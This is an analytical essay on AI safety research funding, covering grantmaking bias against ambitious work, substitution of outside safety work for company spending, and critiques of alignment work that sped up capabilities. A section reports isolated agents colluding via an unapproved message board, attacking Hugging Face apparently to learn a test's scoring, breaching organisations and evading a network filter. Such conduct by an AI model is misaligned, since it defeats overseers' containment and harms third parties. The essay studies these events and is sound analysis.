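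Braun clarified that ambitious researchers can get grants, since all the directions he had listed had some funding. But he expects Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by joining a company and doing less ambitious safety research. Even if funders treated every proposal fairly, someone like Byrnes would still give up most of what he could earn. Braun added that he would probably make the same complaint about any field of research, and that he wasn't claiming grantmakers could easily fix it.

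Coefficient Giving has started to address the gap in pay. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it encourages its strongest grantees to raise their ambitions, and mentions higher salaries and larger compute budgets. But "ambitious" here often means spending more to achieve more. A group that evaluates models could become more ambitious in this sense by doubling its staff and budget while still running the same kinds of tests.

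### Why ambitious proposals are hard to judge

Before renewing a grant, funders usually look at what the first one produced. Someone improving a detector can show them a better score after six months. A theorist may have nothing to show for years, and it can be hard for funders to tell whether the theorist is close to a breakthrough or stuck.

Early milestones also save money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project costs $10 million over five years, including $2 million in the first, and has a 10% chance of success. If half of the failures become obvious after a year, the funder can stop paying for them, and the average cost falls to

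$2 million + 0.55 × $8 million = $6.4 million

The same money then pays for about 56% more attempts. A funder who cares only about expected value therefore has a good reason to prefer ambitious projects that can fail early.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes its agenda as a specific bet that evidence could prove wrong. He thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

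A grantmaker still has to judge whether the bet is a good one. ARC is betting that explaining an interesting behaviour is not much harder than finding it. If so, and training can produce the behaviour, a similar automatic search could find the explanation. Christiano gives this less than even odds. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. To assess this argument, a grantmaker needs to know enough mathematics to judge the comparison and enough about neural networks to see where it might fail.

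One commenter on Braun's post guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate proposals of this kind, and that these people often have strong opinions and projects of their own. The commenter would most like proposals to be judged by the same 10 to 20 people who should ideally be doing all the research. The commenter had 80% confidence in this guess but had never been present for such a funding decision.

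An experiment in medical research suggests that expert judgement can disadvantage original ideas even where there are plenty of experts. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly matched evaluators with grant proposals at a leading university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. If safety research is similar, an original theory of neural networks could score lower for being original, and lower still because the only people qualified to judge it work on the same subject. The scores don't show whether the evaluators were wrong, since some of the novel proposals may have deserved low scores.

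Grantmakers are also short of time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but they rely on a tiny number of advisers to find and check opportunities. One new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in a year. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes an award of $412,500 over two years. Spending $30 million in a year on grants of that size would mean making about 73 of them, or one every three and a half working days. Many grants are larger, so the real pace is slower, but a busy grantmaker might still prefer a proposal that takes only an afternoon to understand.

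In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, which includes steering applicants towards more ambitious ones. This counts against the idea that funders simply wait for applications and choose the safest. Braun suggests that the shortage of evaluators could be eased by asking leading interpretability researchers to assess more proposals, since they get far fewer requests than they could handle.

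The applicants' lack of a track record makes all this harder. One commenter thought that ambitious research programmes tend to come from people with less experience, and that funders were right to set a higher bar for them. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues for the Long-Term Future Fund partly on the ground that someone has to be able to evaluate early-stage researchers working outside major institutions. MATS, a training programme, has tried to teach newcomers research taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth pursuing. Two commenters disagreed about whether this attempt had failed or had only done worse than people hoped, but they agreed that a major cause was that trainees had no good way to find out whether their taste was improving.

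### Alice, Bob and the easier problem

John Wentworth (2024) thinks a field can drift towards easy problems even if nobody dislikes hard ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two new computer science graduates who each spend a few months on alignment, perhaps with a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate between AIs. Alice learns why her problem is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob makes no progress on anything Wentworth considers essential, but he gets some small, tangible results. He feels he is getting somewhere, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him.

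This could change a field quickly if it is repeated over several grants. Suppose that 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. At the end of each grant, 20% of the people on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have results to show, and only they continue. After one grant, 10 people are left on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. After two grants, the numbers are 2 and 32.

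Nobody in this example compares the value of the problems, so the numbers would be the same whether the hard ones were essential or a waste of time. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He describes how a field could come to neglect important work. To show that AI safety has done so, he would need evidence of what the neglected problems are worth, but he mostly assumes their value. He also gives no figures on how many people leave hard problems.

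Alice's leaving may also be a good thing. If she doesn't see how to make progress on the problem, she could well do more good in governance. The field loses if she would have succeeded with more time, or if the next person spends months discovering what she already knows. Funders could prevent this duplication cheaply by paying people to write up why an approach failed.

ARC originally posed Alice's problem, and its history only partly fits the argument. It has worked on difficult theory for years, so funders don't always abandon people who lack quick results. But its researchers reported faster progress after they chose a more concrete goal, which gave them something to measure. Other people can now get funding to work on the problem too. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a page from a British public research funder, lists a project to formalise and mitigate it among grants worth up to £500,000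 each.

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything. He imagines another newcomer, Carol, who notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Its misbehaviour might then be undetectable, and researchers would have no errors to learn from. Carol briefly wonders whether she could do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds goes back to an easier problem. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by telling herself that working on the easier problem will make useful marginal progress.

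This may be true of some people, but it is hard to test. Wentworth says that anyone who avoids a hard problem can find a rationalisation, so nothing a researcher says in defence of easier work could count against his claim. Behaviour would be better evidence. If funders promised a group of researchers several years of support whatever they produced, and most of them still chose easy problems, the need to renew grants could not be the main cause of their choice.

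Wentworth's solution is to recruit different people. He says that many of the field's newcomers have come from student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many safety researchers and funders belong to the movement or have taken ideas from it. Wentworth thinks the typical science student in these clubs lacks the skill to find a way into the hard problems. In his experience, that takes roughly the ability of someone with a doctorate in physics. He would like people with that ability to form a community mostly separate from the current field. One of Braun's commenters was doubtful, because good research taste in another science may not be strong evidence of good taste in alignment.

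### Does reasoning about impact discourage science?

Wentworth blames effective altruism for the people it recruits. Richard Ngo instead blames the way it teaches people to reason, which he thinks is a significant part of why people mostly do the engineering versions of alignment methods. Someone who chooses projects by their estimated effect may end up building monitors, because the effect of a theory of intelligence is harder to estimate. Ngo gave no examples of researchers who had changed their plans for this reason.

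Christiano reasons in a similar way but reaches the opposite conclusion. He gives existing methods of alignment and control a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, and wants a backup plan for that case. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

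By the formula for marginal impact, Δp × V, this estimate requires success to be worth 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 percentage points if ARC's work accounts for the whole 10% chance of success and brings no other benefit. That means cutting the risk from 20% to 16%. If someone else would have had a 5% chance of succeeding without ARC, success has to be worth 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8 points. Neither figure seems too high for a method meant to deal with the core of the problem, though the 10% is much harder to check.

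So people who estimate impact don't always choose small projects. But few of them could get a funder to take numbers like these seriously. Christiano was writing about alignment ten years ago and runs the organisation whose chances he is estimating, which gives him unusual knowledge but also a reason to be optimistic. A newcomer with an equally good idea would struggle to defend any number. Effective altruist reasoning may therefore discourage ambitious projects by unknown people more than ambitious projects in general.

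If Braun is right that almost every field has this bias, effective altruism can't be its main cause, because most fields contain few effective altruists. A simpler explanation than Ngo's is that researchers avoid risky projects because their funders want predictable results, which may be true even of biologists who have never heard of the movement.

### Long grants, small teams and slow learners

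Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether funding terms affect the risks that biologists take. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually fund a particular project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project disappoints may lose the funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time. It lets them change direction and is fairly lenient at the first review. Scientists it drops get two more years of reduced support.

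The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but did not have HHMI's support. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled the HHMI group's. After appointment, HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than this comparison would predict, and 96% more papers among the 1% most cited. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before the appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

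HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, though, and its judges may have spotted people who were about to do their best work. An appointment brings money and prestige as well as lenient terms, so the terms may not fully explain the result. The result is also hard to apply to AI safety because HHMI chooses people who have already excelled, while many applicants for safety grants have barely started. The study gives more support to long, flexible grants for proven safety researchers than to funding bold plans from unknown ones.

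HHMI also gives scientists freedom without requiring them to be ambitious. One of Braun's commenters thought this distinction mattered because people who try to be ambitious often do worse research, ignoring interesting questions that they can't yet see how to scale up. The commenter would rather encourage creative and beautiful research, and expects it to uncover more important things in the long run.

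The size of a research team may matter as well as the length of its grant. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured how far each one displaced the work it was based on:

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here, a is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If a is 60, b is 20 and c is 20, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper without citing the work it built on, and a negative score means that they mostly treat it as an addition to earlier work.

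Larger teams had lower disruption scores. A paper by one person was as likely as a paper by five to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it wasn't mainly because different people join small and large teams. But small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Cautious reviewers may have chosen conventional projects, or the teams may have felt bound by the plans in their proposals. Either explanation would support Braun's complaint about funding.

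Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) dispute the measure itself in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation*. They point out that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers D even if papers are as original as ever. In their analysis, the link between larger teams and lower scores was very small, and it reversed for teams of eight or more. A paper can also displace earlier work without being right or useful. University safety groups are mostly small, so large teams can't be the main reason for any lack of ambition there.

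*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a computer model to study how people in an organisation come to think alike. The model has 30 yes-or-no facts about the world, 50 people with beliefs about them, and an official view. People gradually adopt the official view, while the official view moves towards the beliefs of those who are more accurate than it is. The organisation ends up knowing more when people adopt the official view slowly, because when they adopt it quickly, everyone soon agrees and nobody is left to correct the remaining mistakes.

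This somewhat supports Wentworth's idea of a separate community, and the worry that too many young researchers join the same companies and absorb the same opinions. But in March's model, the organisation can always identify the people who know better than it does, and AI safety has no method for doing this. A separate group whose work nobody else can evaluate might preserve a valuable idea for years or just stay wrong.

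### Universities

A tenured professor can spend ten years on one problem without losing their job, so universities should be a good place for ambitious research. For a long time, alignment benefited little from this because most academics didn't take it seriously. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. According to Transformer, academics' attitudes are changing as the idea of transformative AI becomes more mainstream.

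Tenure protects professors but not the students and junior researchers who do much of the work. They need publications to get their next job, so a professor who gives a student a problem like Alice's puts the student's career at risk. Grants can further shorten the time researchers have to produce results. The University of Waterloo award, for work to make AI agents safer and more reliable, lasts two years, less than half of an HHMI term. The funder bulletin also lists a $10 million programme from Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, for foundational research on AI safety. This programme is closer to what an ambitious academic needs, but its budget is only a quarter of the sum that Coefficient's grantmaker counted for mathematical work in one year.

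More academic interest won't necessarily lead to more ambitious work. One of Braun's commenters thought the easiest people to attract from other fields are machine-learning engineers, who would probably choose the kinds of project Braun considers unambitious.

### Programmes for ambitious safety research

Some institutions have set out to support work that would be hard to do in a company. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that the British government created to fund high-risk research. It launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. The aim is to prove mathematically that an AI's actions are safe enough, which would work roughly like this:

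1. Researchers build a mathematical model of the setting where the AI will act, such as an electricity grid.
2. They write down precisely what must not happen there, such as a blackout.
3. The AI proposes a way of running the grid and supplies a proof that, within the model, it meets the requirement.
4. A much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

If this worked, people would have a guarantee about the system's behaviour before they used it, which is one of Ngo's signs of a scientific approach. The guarantee would be only as good as the model of the world it relied on. If that model included power lines and generators but left out people, a proof based on it would not rule out an AI manipulating the grid's operators. The world in which a general-purpose assistant acts is also much harder to describe than an electricity grid.

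Outside its main programmes, ARIA is funding 15 smaller projects on the mathematics of safe AI, with up to £7.5 million in total. They include the work on Alice's problem and a University of Manchester project on verifying safety at the level of computer hardware. Because the grants are small, ARIA can try many approaches without expecting most of them to succeed.

The UK AI Security Institute has spread its money even more widely. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the institute has since announced the first 60 grants and raised the total to £27 million. If all of that went to the first 60, they would average £450,000 each, which could support a small group for a few years but not an organisation the size of METR. The institute justifies the programme with an argument for ambitious work: methods that succeed on today's models may fail on later ones. The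 programme's partners include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Companies can therefore help pay for research that their own teams might struggle to justify, although a programme that relies on them may find it harder to fund work they dislike. The grants are too recent to judge by their results.

LawZero employs its own researchers to build Yoshua Bengio's AI scientist, and began with about $30 million from philanthropists. As a non-profit, it doesn't need a product, and Bengio's reputation makes up for the organisation's lack of a record. Few people with an equally unusual idea could have raised so much at the start. LawZero therefore shows that a famous scientist can raise money for an ambitious project outside the companies, but it doesn't show that Alice could do the same.

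These programmes have made it easier to begin ambitious work. Their decisions about renewing the first grants may matter more, because a funder that renews only projects with tangible results will keep funding Bob but not Alice.

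## Would companies have made the small improvements anyway, and can these do harm?

Bob's results may be real and still make little difference, because an AI company might have produced them a few months later anyway. His counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with his work and what would have happened without it. Much incremental safety work also improves products, so companies have their own reasons to pay for it. In September 2026, one writer turned this point into a general warning to funders of safety research, which the writer thinks became much more important after the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

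### When outside work replaces a company's own

According to the argument, a company spends more on safety until another dollar there earns as much as another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If outsiders do some of the safety work for free, another dollar of safety spending earns less than before, so the company moves money to capabilities until the two returns are equal again.

Suppose a company would spend 100 on safety work that helps its business, and outsiders supply another 20.

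| | Company spends | Outsiders supply | Total safety work | Moved to capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outside work | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Full substitution | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Half substitution | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| No substitution | 100 | 20 | 120 | 0 |

If the company cuts its own safety spending by the full 20 that outsiders contribute, the outsiders add nothing to safety and in effect give the company 20 to spend on capabilities. If it cuts only 10, half of their contribution still adds to safety.

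Some simple algebra shows what makes the difference. Let b be how quickly the return on safety falls as the total amount of safety work grows, and c how quickly the return on capabilities falls as the company spends more on them. If the company's overall budget is fixed and the outsiders do exactly what it would have paid for, they replace a share of

b/(b + c)

When the two returns fall at the same rate, the share is half. But if the company's capabilities budget is far larger than its safety budget, another 20 would barely change the return on capabilities, so c is close to zero and substitution is almost complete.

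The formula covers only work that the company would have paid for. A company that spends nothing on the mathematics of agency can't cut its spending when someone else funds the subject, so the outsiders' 20 adds the full 20. The writer therefore exempts ambitious alignment research from the argument, which also applies much less to incremental work that reduces the risk of catastrophe without protecting anyone's business.

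The same reasoning applies to jobs. If a safety researcher turns down a job improving a chatbot's behaviour, the company will probably hire someone else. The writer sees a small harm in accepting, because an equally good replacement with no interest in safety might demand more pay. Hiring the safety researcher could therefore save the company money, which it can spend on capabilities. But the writer doesn't conclude that such jobs are useless, because people who worry about catastrophe may do them better, and may object when colleagues improve a safety score by hiding a problem.

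Real companies do not optimise their safety spending precisely, because nobody can calculate what the next dollar will earn and because budgets also depend on leaders' beliefs and staff influence. Outside research can increase a company's spending by showing that a new kind of safety work is worth doing, as Redwood's work on AI control may have done at Google DeepMind. Nobody seems to have measured how much outside research replaces companies' own safety work, so any percentage is a guess.

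Outsiders' work can also help by getting a safety improvement installed sooner, even if the company would eventually have built it anyway. Suppose a monitor cuts the chance of a serious incident from 2% a month to 1%. Installing it four months early prevents about 0.04 incidents on average. The work therefore has an impact if the dangerous model arrives during those four months.

The writer does not think that ignoring substitution has led to many bad grants so far. Until recently, companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to catastrophe. The warning is mainly about future grants, especially for projects that a company could plausibly finish within a couple of months.

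### Do visible failures lead to more safety?

The writer's other argument is that safety work that prevents visible failures may reduce the effort other people would have made in response to them. This would apply even if companies never cut their own spending. When an AI system fails in public, companies, governments and voters become more worried and put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort falls again. The writer compares this to a room with a thermostat, where an extra heater may not make the room any warmer because the thermostat turns down the main heating.

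The level of effort at which this process settles need not be safe. People respond to the failures they see, so a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power gives them no reason to act. The writer divides the future into three phases:

1. AIs can't take over the world, even without special safeguards.
2. AIs could take over if safeguards did not stop them.
3. AIs can take over despite the safeguards, so people depend on the AIs being aligned.

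The writer would welcome more warning signs in the first phase and would prefer companies not to use AI control yet, because it could keep failures small and private. In the second phase, control becomes essential, and the warnings are more likely to be incidents that a company catches internally. Following this advice is dangerous because nobody will know exactly when the first phase ends. The writer admits this and is also unsure how long companies need to put control into practice.

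### How companies responded to the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

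The company responses were substantial:

- On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra, its next flagship model, wherever the work did not meet stricter controls.
- On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks. This was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August.
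- Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

This supports the claim that visible failures can make companies more careful. The pauses delayed valuable products, which safety staff have often struggled to persuade companies to do. But Hugging Face wasn't the only cause. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and Anthropic had its own breaches.

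The extra caution was also partly temporary. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models. This sequence of failure, caution, relaxation and another failure fits a company that adjusts its caution like a thermostat, but it also fits one that is slowly learning to contain a new technology. We also can't tell from the pauses whether OpenAI spent more on safety research.

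There is even less evidence that preventing a failure would have reduced later effort. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if a monitor had stopped the agents on the first day. Such a monitor might also have recorded nearly everything investigators needed, without an attack on another company. Monitoring can reduce the number of victims while increasing the number of warnings, as long as companies disclose what they catch. If they keep it secret, the writer's concern still applies, but requiring disclosure would be a better solution than letting the failures happen.

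### The case against waiting for warnings

Failures can hurt people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The writer's example of a useful warning is an incident in which AIs copy themselves out of a company and hack data centres and cryptocurrencies before people contain them. Such an incident could cause enormous losses, and nobody could be sure in advance that containment would succeed.

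Even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe has to weigh an incident's possible benefits against its possible harms. If an incident has a 30% chance of producing a policy that cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, the average benefit is 0.6 points. If there is also a 10% chance of a bad policy that raises the risk by two points, the benefit falls to 0.4. A 0.4% chance that the incident itself becomes the catastrophe would cancel the rest. These numbers are invented, but small changes in them can determine whether the incident raises or lowers the overall risk.

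Governments' response so far does not show that the Hugging Face breach will lead to strong rules, and three months is too short to judge its effects on policy. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, and that a broader Federal Trade Commission investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that the accord is not legally enforceable.

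The writer does not expect warnings to produce good policy automatically. Covid-19 was a very large warning about pandemics, and the writer thinks countries would now be better prepared if well-funded groups had campaigned for specific measures beforehand. This is a good reason to fund people who can explain incidents and have policies ready, but a weaker reason to withhold safety work. The writer thinks preventing warnings does little harm, partly because neglecting safety might cause small failures early on, and companies would fix these before a larger failure could change policy.

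### How safety researchers helped build chatbots

In August 2026, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) made a more serious charge against practical safety research. It argued that alignment researchers had played a major part in making AI more capable, although they had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo attributes this to a culture he calls "pragmatic alignment", in which people justified research by its estimated effects on the world and almost never called out colleagues who misused such arguments. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, and he includes himself in the criticism.

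Christiano and others at OpenAI had proposed ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves, but in practice they worked largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used it first on simple agents and later on language models. This work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Geoffrey Irving, one of the safety researchers involved, moved to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model, Gopher. He then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used human feedback. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

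Anthropic's first paper presented building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a direct attempt at alignment. The researchers had to create an assistant before they could study how to align it, and that assistant became the predecessor of Claude.

Some of *What just happened?* rests on Ngo's memory and on private conversations. He recalls colleagues defending WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, by arguing that looking things up would make models more honest. A commenter who had worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembered arguing against this at the time. Ngo also reports that a researcher described ChatGPT to him as WebGPT without the web. These accounts make it very plausible that safety arguments helped recruit people to projects that led to ChatGPT, but they do not show how much later ChatGPT would have appeared without those arguments.

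Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of human feedback. Ngo disputes this, citing an OpenAI result in which people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please the people who judged it. Ngo accepts that this could explain much of the difference.

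Ngo's account of people's motives is harder to verify. He thinks the desire for money, prestige and influence led many researchers to accept weak arguments, and that such reasoning is easy to distort because nobody can check what would otherwise have happened. He retracted one of his examples, in which he had criticised Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, for not holding back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power. Commenters had replied that OpenAI withheld the paper for about six months, and that Amodei had reportedly opposed its publication.

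Another commenter thought sincere disagreement explained more than motivated reasoning did. Someone who expects AI to do most alignment research, for example, will be less troubled by work that makes AI more capable. Even if Ngo is right about the harm, many of the people involved may have made an honest mistake.

### Could faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Some safety researchers defended advances in capabilities by pointing to an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that could make later progress dangerously sudden. Suppose that, because of work today, AI can do most scientific research by 2030 instead of 2034. Companies will have fewer chips in 2030 than in 2034, so the next step, to AI far beyond human ability, might take two years instead of one. People would have four fewer years to prepare before the first step, but one more year between the two steps to study nearly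 dangerous AI.

Ngo objects that progress usually builds on earlier progress, and that safety researchers found reasons to speed up almost everything that might have limited it later. Demonstrations of what AI could do also attracted money for more chips. He notes that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He argues that if better software alone can now make AI improve very quickly, trying to use up spare hardware only brought that moment closer.

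One commenter on *What just happened?* answered that software would still improve more slowly on a smaller stock of chips, as in the example. But the commenter also granted that impressive systems may increase investment in hardware, which weakens the argument. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI that is hard for people to check, defends much of the work Ngo criticises, but even he considers the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect.

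### What did safety gain in return?

Marks agrees that alignment research increased AI's commercial value, and thinks this was basically inevitable. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment problems, so methods that reduce them also help sell the products. In his view, Ngo still has to show that the harm outweighed the benefits. Current models could cause much more havoc than they do, usually write reasoning that people can monitor, and can help with research whose results are hard to check automatically. Marks thinks these advantages owe a lot to the decision to build AI from language models.

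Ngo replied that most of the good news was luck. Marks accepted that luck needs to be separated from useful safety work, but neither had a way to measure the two. They would need to know how much a project advances alignment research and how much sooner it brings dangerous AI. Suppose alignment research normally makes one unit of progress a month, and a project adds two units but brings dangerous AI forward by three months. When that AI arrives, alignment research is one unit behind where it would have been without the project. If the project had brought the AI forward by only one month, alignment research would have been one unit ahead.

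The answer also depends on the comparison, because a project can be better than doing nothing and still be a poor use of talented researchers. One participant thought that, at a given level of capability, alignment was probably no worse than it would have been without the safety community. But people in that community might have achieved more if they had refused to build more capable models and put all their effort into safety.

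Another commenter argued that early progress on obvious problems may be worthless, because companies will solve them once they need to. In this commenter's view, earlier progress only means the problems are solved sooner, which leaves fewer years to work on problems that companies can't easily see. Someone replied that this confuses two thresholds. A company may fix a problem once it is visible enough to hurt sales, but governments may need far stronger evidence to halt development until researchers solve it. If nobody is going to halt development to wait for a solution, having one early is valuable.

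Attempts to measure safety progress can also end up measuring capability. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, according to one of its researchers in the discussion of *What just happened?* A company could therefore improve its safety scores by releasing a more capable model. The correlation does not show that safety research caused the advance in capabilities. Another commenter asked whether the correlation still held for models from 2025 and 2026.

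The substitution argument and Ngo's history partly conflict. If OpenAI would soon have used human feedback without any safety researchers, then those researchers' work on it did little for safety but also did little to speed up AI. Critics and defenders should therefore apply the same assumption about what would have happened anyway to both the benefits and the harms. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if researchers have become more replaceable over time. Few people were trying to build chatbots with human feedback before 2022, so individual researchers could make a large difference, good or bad. In 2026, companies have many more engineers and much stronger commercial reasons to do similar work.

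*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls for overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capabilities in the name of safety. It argues that people put more effort into finding arguments for such work than against it, because the work is well rewarded and any one group can go ahead even if others object. Such a high standard is a sensible correction for this bias when a project clearly aims to build a stronger model. It helps less with a monitor or a better training method, because people disagree about whether such projects advance capabilities at all.

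### Does ambitious work avoid these problems?

Ambitious research that no company wants is unlikely to duplicate what companies would have done anyway. A theory of how minds form goals is also unlikely to prevent a public failure next month, so the argument that small fixes remove useful warning signs gives little reason to delay it. But these advantages depend on who wants the research and when it becomes useful, so not every ambitious project has them. Companies already pay for interpretability research, for instance.

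Discoveries made out of curiosity can also speed up AI. Ngo supports research on double descent, the finding that a network's errors can rise and then fall again as it gets larger, though he admits it is quite relevant to capabilities. One reader of his earlier writing argued that scientific insights are riskier than engineering in this respect because they apply more widely. Ngo's intuition is that conceptual research helps alignment more than capabilities, but he acknowledged that he still had to explain why. He hopes to use a better understanding of intelligence to align neural networks that companies would build anyway, but the companies could use the same understanding to improve those networks.

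Ambitious groups have also made strategic choices that could have done great harm. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of safety strategy, pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pioneer of agent foundations, once planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team. He thought Ngo had judged more practical groups harshly while saying too little about this plan. Dai believes MIRI still had the plan in 2016, based on its earlier statements and a former employee's account, but others in the discussion disagreed.

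Ngo argued that the plan would do little harm if it failed, because MIRI intended to solve the theory first and would never build the AI if it got stuck. This defence is weaker for a partial success, since a small team might have understood enough to build a powerful system but not enough to make it safe. Practical researchers get at least some warning from the systems they test.

MIRI later kept its research private by default because it worried about helping others build more capable AI. But outsiders can't correct mistakes or build on results they never see, and researchers who keep their work secret can also lose funding. Jan Kulveit said that in early 2023 the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published none of these ideas and continued with theoretical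 work. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding increased in 2026. Kulveit complained that researchers get almost no credit for deciding not to take a harmful step.

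## How do short timelines and automated research change the choice?

Even a theory that gives companies nothing to exploit will do no good if it arrives after dangerous AI. People who expect such AI within a few years therefore tend to prefer incremental work, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team does. A company could be using an improved monitor next year, when a ten-year project would have barely begun. Systems built in the next few years will also probably resemble today's, so a method that works on current language models has a good chance of working on the dangerous ones.

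How much value a long project loses depends on the whole range of dates when dangerous AI might arrive. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it arrives within three years, a 25% chance that it arrives in three to ten years, and a 45% chance that it takes longer. A ten-year project then keeps 45% of the expected value it would have with unlimited time. If a one-year incremental project keeps 90%, the long project is the better choice if it would be worth more than twice as much with unlimited time. Someone who planned only for the midpoint of this forecast, which is less than ten years away, would wrongly count the long project as worthless.

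Current forecasts are at least this broad. In July 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave Wiblin a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. But he can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave a median of 2030 earlier in the year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance that it takes until after 2050. On Ord's forecast, a ten-year project that starts now has a better than even chance of finishing in time. Ord would rather have different people specialise in different time horizons, and he rejects the advice that everyone should choose work that produces results within a year or two.

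### Should people plan for the shortest timelines?

Some people focus on short timelines even though they think longer ones are more likely, because they expect their work to make more difference if AI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, examines this argument. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the danger and an AI takeover will be more likely, so each researcher may reduce the risk by more. With longer timelines, though, the field has time to gain money, researchers and knowledge.

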